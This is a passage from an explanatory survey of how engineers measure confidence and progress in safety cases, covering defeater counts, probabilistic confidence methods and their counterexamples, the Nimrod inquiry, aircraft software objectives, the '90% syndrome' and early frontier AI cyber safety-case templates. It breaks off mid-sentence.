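Two separate reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many doubts neither reviewer found. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have borrowed it to count faults. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 doubts, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's doubts. If that reviewer also found half of all doubts, the total is about 20. Together the two found 16, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the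 reviewers worked independently and that every doubt is equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training tend to find the same obvious doubts and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low.

### Does removing a doubt raise confidence?

When a team refutes a defeater, its confidence might rise above the earlier level or only return to it. Barrett and colleagues leave this open, but in a worked example they assume for illustration that it rises. In that example, refuting the defeater against detection raises confidence in the evidence from 0.6 to 0.85 and in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25.

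The answer seems to depend on whether the assessor had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose somebody suggests that nobody reads monitoring alerts at weekends. An assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. The assessor would be 30% confident in the detection claim if it is true, and 90% confident if it is not. Overall confidence is then

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90% = 78%.

An assessor who had never thought about weekends probably started at 90% confidence, fell to 78% when the doubt came up, and returns to 90% once staff records show that somebody is always on duty. An assessor who had weekends in mind all along started at 78%, and the same records raise that to 90%.

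The team can't count on the investigation to raise confidence. It has an 80% chance of raising confidence from 78% to 90% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 30%, which averages to 78%, the same as before. A search that finds nothing can still raise confidence in the rest of the case if the reviewers would probably have found any serious flaw.

Adding a new doubt and then eliminating it always raises the Baconian score, unless every earlier doubt had already been eliminated. With 4 of 5 doubts eliminated, a new doubt lowers the score from 4/5 to 4/6, and eliminating it raises the score to 5/6. This happens whether the new doubt was serious or absurd.

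### Padding the list

A team can exploit this by adding easy doubts. Suppose it has eliminated 10 of 20 doubts, and the other 10 are serious. If it lists 80 trivial ones, such as memory errors in a word processor, and dismisses them all, it has eliminated 90 of 100. Its score has risen from 50% to 90%, though it has not addressed any of the serious doubts. The number remaining is still 10, which is a good reason to report that number instead. But if the number remaining becomes a target, the easiest way to keep it low is to stop looking for new doubts.

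In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) call such practices "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving defeaters out and misclassifying them. They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related documentation, and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly. They used these criteria to design a standard form that records what the defeater is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team is dealing with it.

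Several of the criteria would make padding harder. The team has to explain why it included or dismissed each defeater, assess its severity and likelihood, and record any risk left after mitigation. It also has to keep the objections and replies, so a later reviewer can see how the team reached its decision. Gohar and colleagues found some defeaters in the literature too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". A team could dismiss such a defeater quickly but would struggle to fill in a card for it.

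The cards also record risks that a count of statuses leaves out. One card, about a small drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about nearby aircraft, has the status "open". Another, about a molecular circuit made of DNA whose reactions drift out of their intended order, has the status "mitigated", but it also lists remaining problems: the circuit is still sensitive to temperature, and timing errors may build up when several circuits run in sequence. A tally of the two cards would be one mitigated out of two, or 50%.

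Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two case studies and published twelve more examples, but have not yet studied how other teams would use them. They accept that defeater hacking could continue, since a team can fill in cards carefully for minor doubts and leave out a major one. Their suggested remedies include drawing doubts automatically from system logs and past failures, and bringing in third-party assessors. An outside assessor has less reason to pad the list, but would still have to judge how much each doubt matters before a total could be very informative.

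## Confidence in the conclusion as a percentage

An assessor can estimate the probability that the top claim is true instead of counting claims or doubts. This estimate is closer to what an evaluator needs to know, and its meaning is more stable than that of a count. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of two safety cases has the same degree of belief in both, however many claims each one contains. Engineers disagree about whether such a probability can be calculated reliably.

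### Probabilities inside and outside the claim

A claim can contain a probability, such as "the shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand". Bloomfield and Rushby call this an internal probability, because the argument has to support it with evidence such as failure data from tests. Some nuclear safety cases make claims of this kind. An external probability is an assessor's confidence that the claim is true, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in a thousand.

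Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in the conclusion to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes how reliable such predictions are, not how sunny the day will be.

A developer can be more confident in a safety claim if the claim allows a higher probability of harm. For example, it is easier to be confident that a system's chance of causing cyber losses above $1 billion is at most 1% a year than that the system poses no cyber risk at all. If confidence in a top claim rises from 60% to 90%, the evidence may have improved or the developer may have weakened the claim.

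Neither figure is the risk that the system poses. To estimate that, Bloomfield and Rushby combine them:

risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if the argument is wrong),

where *P* is confidence in the argument. Suppose the claim is that a system has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure each year. An assessor is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the chance would be 1 in 10 if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then

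0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 6 in 1,000, which is six times the figure in the claim. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to 1 in 10,000, with the same confidence, would only reduce the overall chance to about 5 in 1,000. Raising confidence in the original claim to 99% would reduce it to 2 in 1,000.

### Passing confidence up an argument

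To calculate confidence in a top claim, an assessor usually starts with a figure for each of the lowest claims and works upwards. Two simple ways to combine the figures are to multiply them or take their weighted average. Two families of methods are more elaborate.

In a Bayesian network, each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims it depends on. A claim that depends on two others needs four entries, and a claim that depends on ten needs 1,024. Software then calculates the probability of the top claim. The tables can represent dependence between claims, as in the software-testing example, but somebody has to identify it. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a method that generates the network from the safety case diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the diagram doesn't show how subclaims depend on one another, so the generated network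 has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main advantage.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose an assessor assigns 0.6 to "monitoring works" and 0.1 to "monitoring does not work", and leaves 0.3 unassigned because the evidence is thin. Belief in "monitoring works" is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in its negation, is 0.9. With an ordinary probability, the assessor would have to divide the 0.3 between the two possibilities.

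Evidence from a second, independent source can narrow the gap between belief and plausibility. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "monitoring works" and leaves 0.5 unassigned. Under Dempster's rule, the assessor multiplies each figure from one source by each figure from the other, drops the contradictory combination, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Belief rises to 0.79 and plausibility to 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby take the many proposed alternatives to this rule as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

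Subjective logic, a related theory, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies it to systems already in operation, where new data can change confidence in the safety case.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

In a 2016 NASA study, Graydon and Holloway collected twelve proposals for quantifying confidence, from fifteen papers. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related kinds of evidential reasoning, five use Bayesian networks, and one, Yamamoto's, uses weighted averages. The proposers usually supported their methods with a worked example that gave a plausible result, not with an experiment or a historical study.

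Graydon and Holloway looked for implausible results, because even one can cast doubt on a method, while a single plausible result can't show that the method is trustworthy. They reproduced the papers' own examples and then altered them, keeping the original weights and rules where they could so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing a method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve papers. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example in the third did not lend itself to a plausible variant.

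Many of the counterexamples combine a serious weakness with strong results. For example, Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Zeng, Lu and Zhong to engine software with four safety requirements. The method spreads belief over a scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. When confidence in all four requirements was very high, the method assigned 98.8% of the belief in the top claim to "very high". When they lowered confidence in the fourth to very low, the figure was still 97.3%.

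Another method, by Nair and colleagues, has an analyst answer questions about how a team compiled its list of hazards, such as whether somebody independent checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine that one engineer compiles the list and another checks it, and that both have a long record of incompetence. Because the checker is independent and both engineers' incompetence is well documented, the method could still produce very high confidence in the list.

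Nair and colleagues also surveyed 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the survey is strong evidence for the method, since the experts had no data on how well it works. Graydon and Holloway conclude that quantitative methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system.

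Three tests have been suggested for methods that calculate confidence in a safety argument. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results. Finally, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. Passing the first test alone would not be enough, because a method that always gave medium confidence would pass it.

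Counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might be accurate enough in most cases, but say its proponents would need empirical studies to show this.

### A hazard list that nobody trusts

In a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, confidence that the hazard list is complete hardly affects confidence in the system's safety. The assessor is 90% confident that the team has eliminated the two known hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete, from 85% to 99.9% and then to 0.1%, but the resulting confidence in safety stayed between 86% and 90%. They find it implausible that anyone who completely distrusted a hazard analysis would be 86% confident in the system's safety.

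The result barely changes because an incomplete list has little weight in the network. A missing hazard matters only if information about it was obtainable, and even then the premises have an 80% probability of being adequate. Confidence in safety therefore can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, even if the list is certain to be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues called these table entries "very arbitrary" and said that experts and stakeholders should discuss them.

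(The published results correspond to a 20% chance that the missing information was obtainable, but the inputs that Graydon and Holloway print give 85%. With 85%, the lowest result would be 74.7%, which is still implausibly high.)

Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply the 90% by confidence in completeness, so the result falls to 0.09% in the pessimistic case. (They print 0.009%, because they misstate the input as 0.01%.)

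They consider their results appropriate, but 0.09% is also hard to accept as the probability that the system is safe. It would mean that the assessor is almost certain the system is dangerous, whereas an assessor who distrusts a hazard analysis has little idea whether the system is safe. The figure makes more sense as the probability that this argument succeeds.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mention a formula that separates ignorance from danger. If the justification for a step fails, confidence in the conclusion becomes 50%, which stands for knowing nothing either way. For confidence *a* in the subclaims and *b* in the justification, the formula is

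confidence in the conclusion = *ab* + 0.5(1 − *b*).

Applied to the hazard list, the three approaches give very different answers:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Zhao and colleagues' network | Multiplication | 50% if the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% | 50.0% |

The approaches give nearly the same result when confidence in the list is very high. When it is very low, their results range from almost zero to 86%, because each assumes something different about what an incomplete list means. Even 50% is ambiguous, since an assessor could give that figure with little evidence or with strong evidence on both sides. A Dempster–Shafer assessment could show ignorance more clearly by giving the claim a low belief and a high plausibility.

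### Logic first, probability last

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also replied, more basically, that nobody should have calculated anything for these arguments. This is the same reply as for averages that hide a weak claim. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the logic is valid and that evidence and justifications support each step. A sideclaim with 0.1% confidence would fail this check. Assessors then look for defeaters and resolve them, and assign probabilities only after that. (One passage puts defeaters before logic, but probability still comes last.)

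They argue that other methods use a single calculation to assess an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength. Assurance 2.0 assesses these separately, so it can use simple formulas suited to each step instead of the product rule throughout.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the final number a limited role. It can help assessors compare two arguments, find claims they accepted with less certainty than others, or decide how much assurance a less critical system needs. The guidelines for aircraft software, for example, have five levels of rigour, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that confidence estimates could help justify relaxing requirements at the lower levels.

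Their reply still gives no cut-off between a sideclaim that an assessor would obviously reject and one that is good enough. They calculate a result for 85% confidence in the hazard list and would reject the list at 0.01%. Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap in how Assurance 2.0 treats evidence, and suggest that the threshold depends on the system and its risks. Two assessors with slightly different thresholds could therefore disagree about whether a case should have a number.

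The reply also doesn't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why their method avoids the known counterexamples and illustrate it with worked examples. This is a good reason to prefer their method to the ones that fail, but it doesn't show that claims given 95% confidence are true about 95% of the time.

### Confidence as a measure of progress

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a team must finish the case and resolve its open defeaters before giving it a confidence figure. Barrett and colleagues likewise say that confidence in a claim is "meaningless" while a defeater is open against it or anything it rests on. Branches without open defeaters can keep their figures. In the seven-day fragment, a team with an open defeater against detection could report 81% confidence in revision and 56% in removal, but no figure for the seven-day claim.

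Calculated confidence in the top claim therefore can't track progress, but it can still help with planning if the team assumes a value for the missing part. Suppose the team expects 90% confidence in detection once the monitoring is ready. With the other figures unchanged, confidence in the seven-day claim would then be about 33%. The team would know before building the monitoring that it also needed a better shutdown drill. But the 33% is a forecast based on an assumption, and it would be misleading to read it as the current state of the case.

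An assessor can also estimate how likely the top claim is to be true before the argument is finished. But these estimates don't measure progress, because the assessor can't expect new evidence to raise them on average. If an assessor at 70% is sure that next month's tests will justify 90%, the estimate should already be 90%.

A completion figure should rise predictably as a team carries out its plan, but confidence in the finished system should not. If that confidence rises by the same amount every month, the assessor is probably leaving foreseeable good news out of each estimate, or reporting what managers want to hear. A team can predictably raise confidence in the current system, however, by adding a safeguard.

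### A panel of language models

All these methods need probabilities for the lowest-level claims, but the data to estimate them are often lacking. For example, no test can show how likely executives are to shut down a profitable AI system when the emergency protocol requires it. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate such probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own.

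A panel of 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the same ones that assessed the defeaters in the cyber case, took the place of human experts. Each instance received one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer was a weighted average that gave more weight to instances whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

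Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and their answers were already known. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the website's human forecasters and had a better calibration score. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The humans had an advantage because their forecasts came from just before each question closed and could reflect months of later news. The panel's members tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.053).

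This is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If the answer to 40 of the 100 questions had been "yes", a panel that answered 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but of little use.

For the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times. The estimates for each of the eight defeaters had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points, so the results were fairly repeatable. But seven of the eight averages lay within 11 points of one another, which may mean the panel could not distinguish those defeaters well. Fifty copies of one model can also make the same mistake, even if they are assigned different roles.

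Newer models would probably forecast better than GPT-4o-mini, and Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts. Estimates for a safety case would still be difficult to check, because many of its claims concern events that may never happen or that nobody would observe.

### What practitioners use

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 used some form of review, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system, while another 13 knew of such methods but had never applied one in practice. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may be different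 elsewhere.

Ten participants said the results were hard to interpret. If a calculation gives 0.82, a team still has to decide whether that is enough to deploy the system, and whether 0.87 would be. One participant did not want to tell a regulator that the team was 86% confident its system would not harm someone, because the regulator would ask for proof. Another asked whom to trust if two people entered different numbers. Graydon and Holloway had made the related criticism that few of the research papers explain how to turn a confidence figure into a decision.

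Thirteen participants named extra work as a barrier. One Dempster–Shafer method needs four numbers for each of the lowest claims and three for each claim above them, while one Bayesian method needs two for every claim. For a case with 500 claims, 300 of them at the lowest level, the first method needs 1,800 numbers and the second needs 1,000, all of which someone has to choose and a reviewer has to check.

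A newer method called Certus expresses confidence in words instead of numbers. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), an assessor can write "I have very high belief that this claim is true", and software uses such statements to derive confidence in higher-level claims. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that Certus requires less effort on average than a Bayesian or a Dempster–Shafer method, but the most complex decisions of the three in the worst case. These estimates come from the method's own developers and rely on a model of the effort involved, so they don't show that practitioners will adopt it.

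The one participant with a positive opinion had used Bayesian methods and found that experts could usefully revise an arbitrary starting figure. This participant evidently looked for doubts as well, and described a search for defeaters that revealed about 25 problems the company's earlier safety cases had missed.

### False precision

Critics of quantification worry that a calculated figure will look more reliable than the judgements behind it. One idea in the practitioner interviews was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". The 89.460% for the hazard list has five significant figures, but it depends on table entries that the method's authors called very arbitrary. Graydon and Holloway expect some readers to trust such a number more than a verbal judgement with equally little support.

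Small errors in the inputs can also add up. The seven-day fragment has seven inputs, which give a result of 17%. If each input could be five percentage points too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 11% to 27%.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1986 Challenger disaster as an example of the danger. Engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not adequately reflect those doubts.

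Words can mislead as well, because people interpret them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of decision-makers who understood "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Two assessors who both report "high" confidence in a claim may mean 70% and 99%, and may not notice that they disagree until they write down numbers. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures, but still think trying can improve a safety case.

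Hafver and colleagues would avoid probabilities and mark each claim as true, false or uncertain. To call a claim true, an assessor needs enough consistent evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source and a sound method. With weaker evidence, the claim is uncertain unless the team can justify treating it as an assumption. They reject the 50% formula, like other probabilities, because it may suggest more precision than the available knowledge supports.

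Under Hafver and colleagues' rules, any remaining uncertainty leaves the top claim uncertain, so a case with one small gap gets the same verdict as a case with fifty large ones. They defend this because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainties, but it means the verdict is no better than a probability for tracking progress. They have not yet tested the approach on real cases.

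The danger of false precision depends partly on who sees the number. An analyst comparing two versions of an argument can change the inputs and check whether the comparison still holds, but an executive who receives only the result can't. Rounding removes the spurious digits but doesn't improve the inputs, so "about 90%" for the hazard list would be as poorly supported as 89.460%.

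## What completion counts have shown in practice

For decades, engineers outside AI have counted hazards closed, objectives met and tests passed. The inquiry into the loss of an RAF aircraft shows in detail what can happen when the people who approve a safety case don't know how much of it is unfinished.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

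The Nimrod aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work from 2001, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, which ended in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The three organisations were supposed to identify the aircraft's hazards, assess them and reduce the risks.

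Haddon-Cave found that when BAE handed over its part, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. Hazard H73, which was in both groups, was the risk of a catastrophic fire from a duct that carried hot engine air through a bay where fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that this duct ignited the fire on XV230.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and its adviser, QinetiQ, the impression that it had properly completed the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team and QinetiQ could have found this out, but the project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. In a speech, *Zen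 and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

### What a count would have shown

At most 60% of the hazards were closed at the handover. The Nimrod case is poor evidence that completion percentages mislead people, because BAE gave its customer an assurance instead of a percentage. An honest count would have been better, because the customer would have known that the work was unfinished and might have asked which hazards were still open.

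But it would not have stayed useful for long. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. A tally of hazards dealt with would have counted H73 as finished, and could have reached 100% without any change to the duct or the fuel system.

Other errors would not have shown up in a count at either stage. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the regulator that the government set up after the inquiry, describes several of them:

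- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire broke out. There was no such system there.
- It stated that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, the duct also supplied an extra air-conditioning system throughout the flight.
- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006.

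Each of these statements made a hazard look better controlled than it was, so each could have helped somebody mark that hazard as closed. Maintenance engineers or aircrew would probably have noticed the mistakes, but Haddon-Cave found that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The safety case also missed the danger of a valve just ahead of the bay, although fuel had escaped from it on earlier flights. The fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, escaped through this valve and ran back along the fuselage into the bay. A team could therefore have closed every hazard on the list and still have missed the most likely source of the fuel. Haddon-Cave believes that a competent safety case would have identified the dangers of both the duct and the refuelling system, and that XV230 would not then have been lost.

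Haddon-Cave found related faults in other military safety cases. Many gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, just as an unweighted count gives them equal weight. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. He also recommends an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who warns that nobody can judge an argument by the number of nodes in its diagram. One of Kelly's example diagrams contains the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply refers the reader to the hazard log. Claim coverage, as the AdvoCATE tool calculates it, would count this as one developed claim even if 40% of the hazards in the log were open.

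A safety case can be acceptable while some items remain open. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, reported that one of its safety reviews was "on track against plan", meaning on schedule, although 143 shortfalls would remain open after the cut-off date. To justify continuing to operate, AWE relied on eight specific fixes, a funded plan for the 143 shortfalls and a restated argument that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. A reader might disagree with that argument, but AWE stated how many shortfalls were open and gave reasons for continuing despite them.

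### Objectives for aircraft software

A completion count has a much clearer meaning in the certification of aircraft software. DO-178C, the guidelines with 71 objectives for the most critical software, sets fewer objectives when a failure would do less harm:

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
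| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems determines the level, which determines the list of objectives. The manufacturer agrees a plan with the regulator before doing most of the work. It can propose an unusual way of meeting an objective, but it can't split one into ten or reword one to fit the evidence. Using a fixed list avoids most of the problems of counting claims, because the total doesn't grow as the team learns more and two people will count the same number of objectives.

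Every objective on the list is compulsory. Software that meets all the Level B objectives has met 69 of the 71 for Level A, or 97%, but it does not qualify for Level A approval. One of the two missing objectives requires a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the logic of the code. The other requires the manufacturer to check any compiler-added machine code that it cannot trace to the source code. Level A also requires independent checks on more of the shared objectives. The same software may be acceptable for a less critical function, where the two objectives don't apply.

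The percentage of objectives closed is a good measure of compliance but a fairly crude measure of how much work is left. Each objective applies to all of the software, so the one that requires the program to comply with its high-level requirements stays open until the team has tested every requirement. A team may spend months on testing without closing any objectives, then close several in a week.

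The US Federal Aviation Administration has used a different percentage to schedule its reviews. Its guidance suggests that inspectors examine the development work once about half of the requirements, design and code is complete. A rough figure is reasonable for this purpose because an overestimate leads to an early visit, not to the approval of unsafe software.

A regulator can also approve software with known faults. The manufacturer has to list the unresolved problems in its final summary so the regulator can decide whether they are acceptable. The Nimrod project team signed off its safety case without such a summary.

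Even full compliance mainly shows that the software does what its requirements specify, and is much weaker evidence that those requirements are safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The software worked as specified, but the specification allowed it to act on a single sensor's reading. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave warns that compliance can bring a "false comfort" and make people concentrate on the process and overlook the problem.

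### NASA's percentages

NASA also uses completion figures, but for separate activities. NASA's *Organizational Goals of Software Assurance Metrics* lists measures for the staff who check the quality and safety of its software. It derives them with Goal-Question-Metric, the method behind claim coverage in AdvoCATE, so each percentage has a question attached:

| Question | What the percentage measures |
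|---|---|
| Are the requirements detailed enough for development and testing? | Completion of each area of traceability |
| Do the requirements deal adequately with the hazards? | Completion of the links between each hazard and the software |
| Does the test programme provide adequate coverage? | Testing completed, and requirements successfully tested |
| Is the assurance work going to plan? | Required training completed by each member of staff |

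Traceability is a record of which parts of the design, code and tests come from each requirement. If a hazard isn't linked to any requirement, the software may not control it, so when the percentage of linked hazards is low, the team has specific hazards to investigate. A result of 100% is less informative, because a hazard can be linked to a requirement that doesn't control it properly.

The two testing percentages can differ considerably, and a single "percentage complete" could mean either. Suppose a project has one test for each requirement and has run 90% of the tests, but the software failed a third of those. Its testing is 90% complete, but it has successfully tested only 60% of its requirements.

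NASA lists other measures alongside these percentages. One is the number of requirements a project adds, deletes or changes after setting its baseline, which shows whether the denominator has changed. Others are the age and severity of reported problems. For whether safety-critical code is safe, NASA lists no completion percentage, only cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. This measure is useful because complex code is harder to test, but it doesn't show whether the code is safe.

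A workshop in Washington in March 2003 tried to find an indicator for safety work as a whole. *Report of the Safety & Security TWG 27th March 2003* (Caseley and Murdoch, 2003) describes a graph that shows, week by week, how many hazards a project has identified, how many it has assessed and how many it has found ways to mitigate. Managers could use the gap between hazards identified and mitigations identified to judge progress and to see that new requirements might be coming. The lines would jump after events such as a formal hazard study.

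The published graph is speculative and does not show data from a real project. On the Nimrod, a graph like this would probably have shown a wide gap at the handover. But it cannot solve a problem that Caseley and Murdoch also raise, which is how to measure progress towards "an end state that cannot be defined", since nobody can be sure of having found every hazard. They also ask whether finding many possible failures indicates an effective safety process or a poor one. A team that searches harder will widen the gap on the graph, at least for a while.

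### Staying at 90%

Experience with software projects suggests that completion figures are a poor guide to how much work is left, even apart from whether they measure safety. Brooks (1975), who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that coding is "90 percent finished" for half of the total coding time. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a typical project that reaches about 90% on its original schedule, then stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time.

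A simple example produces the same pattern. Suppose a manager plans a project to take 100 days, but it will really take 200. At first the manager reports the share of planned days used. On day 90 the manager reports 90%, and by then it is obvious that the work will not be finished in ten days. The manager doesn't want to report a lower figure than last time, so the reported percentage rises slowly to 100% over the remaining 110 days.

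| Day | Reported completion | Share of the real time used | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45% | 22.5% | 155 |
| 90 | 90% | 45% | 110 |
| 145 | 95% | 72.5% | 55 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A reader who extrapolates from the report on day 90 will expect the project to finish in 10 days, but it will take another 110. Extrapolating from the report on day 145 is hardly better. At the average pace so far, the last 5% would take about 8 days, but it will take 55.

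Abdel-Hamid (1988) used a computer simulation to study the pattern in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*. He attributed it to the combination of managers underestimating the work at the start and being unable, for much of the project, to see how much of it is done. While progress is hard to see, they tend to infer it from the time and money spent, as the manager in the example does. Ford and Sterman used a simulation of product development to study the effect of rework. When teams start tasks before the tasks they depend on are finished, they build on undiscovered mistakes and later have to redo some of the work. People may also conceal problems they know about.

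Managers sometimes distort their reports deliberately. In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed software project managers and found that the managers biased their status reports about 60% of the time. They were twice as likely to make a report too optimistic as too pessimistic. These figures depend on what the managers were willing to admit.

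None of this research establishes how often projects get stuck near 90% or how long they usually stay there. Brooks was generalising from experience, the simulations show how a stall can happen, and the survey is about honesty in reporting. Readers therefore have no standard way to correct a figure of 90%.

The same causes are likely to affect safety cases, where teams may leave difficult claims until last and reviewers can reopen finished ones. Aurora began driverless deliveries about six months after its safety case reached 97%. Some of that time may have been spent on things other than the last 3%, but a forecast of a few more weeks based on the 97% figure would still have been too short.

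A count should predict the remaining effort reasonably well when the unfinished items resemble the finished ones and the list has stopped growing. A team that has run 900 of 1,000 similar tests in nine weeks can expect to run the remaining 100 in about a week. But the team can't use the count to predict how long it will take to fix any problems those tests reveal.

### Whether counts predict accidents

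It is even harder to find out whether systems with more complete safety cases have fewer accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective and worth the cost. If it is unclear how much a safety case reduces accidents, there is little basis for saying how much better it is to have closed 90% of the hazards than 60%.

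The Nimrod can't settle this, because it is a single case that investigators examined only because an aircraft had crashed. Other aircraft may have flown safely for decades with just as many open hazards, without prompting an inquiry. A fair test would follow many similar systems whose safety cases were at different stages of completion when they entered service. Serious accidents are so rare that such a test could take decades.

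The Nimrod's record shows how little a long period without accidents can prove. The fleet's 30 years of flying had reassured the team that prepared its safety case. But British Aerospace, BAE's predecessor, had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989, so the fleet had flown with it for about 15 years when BAE handed over its work in 2004. If the fleet had a 3% chance each year of a fire like the one on XV230, it would still have had about a 63% chance (0.97¹⁵) of getting through those 15 years without one.

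## Safety cases for frontier AI

A frontier AI developer has no list of objectives it must meet, whereas a manufacturer of aircraft software knows its objectives from the start. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", and many of the published examples are sketches or templates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case that breaks the safety claim down into dangerous capabilities the model must not have. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

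### The cyber inability template

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which includes the branch behind the seven-day fragment, is an early and fairly detailed attempt. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published it in November 2024. The template is for an inability argument, an argument that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument because it is the simplest and best understood.

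The branch for novel attacks is short, with a single claim resting directly on the evidence for monitoring, revision and removal. The branch for conventional attacks is much longer and has three steps:

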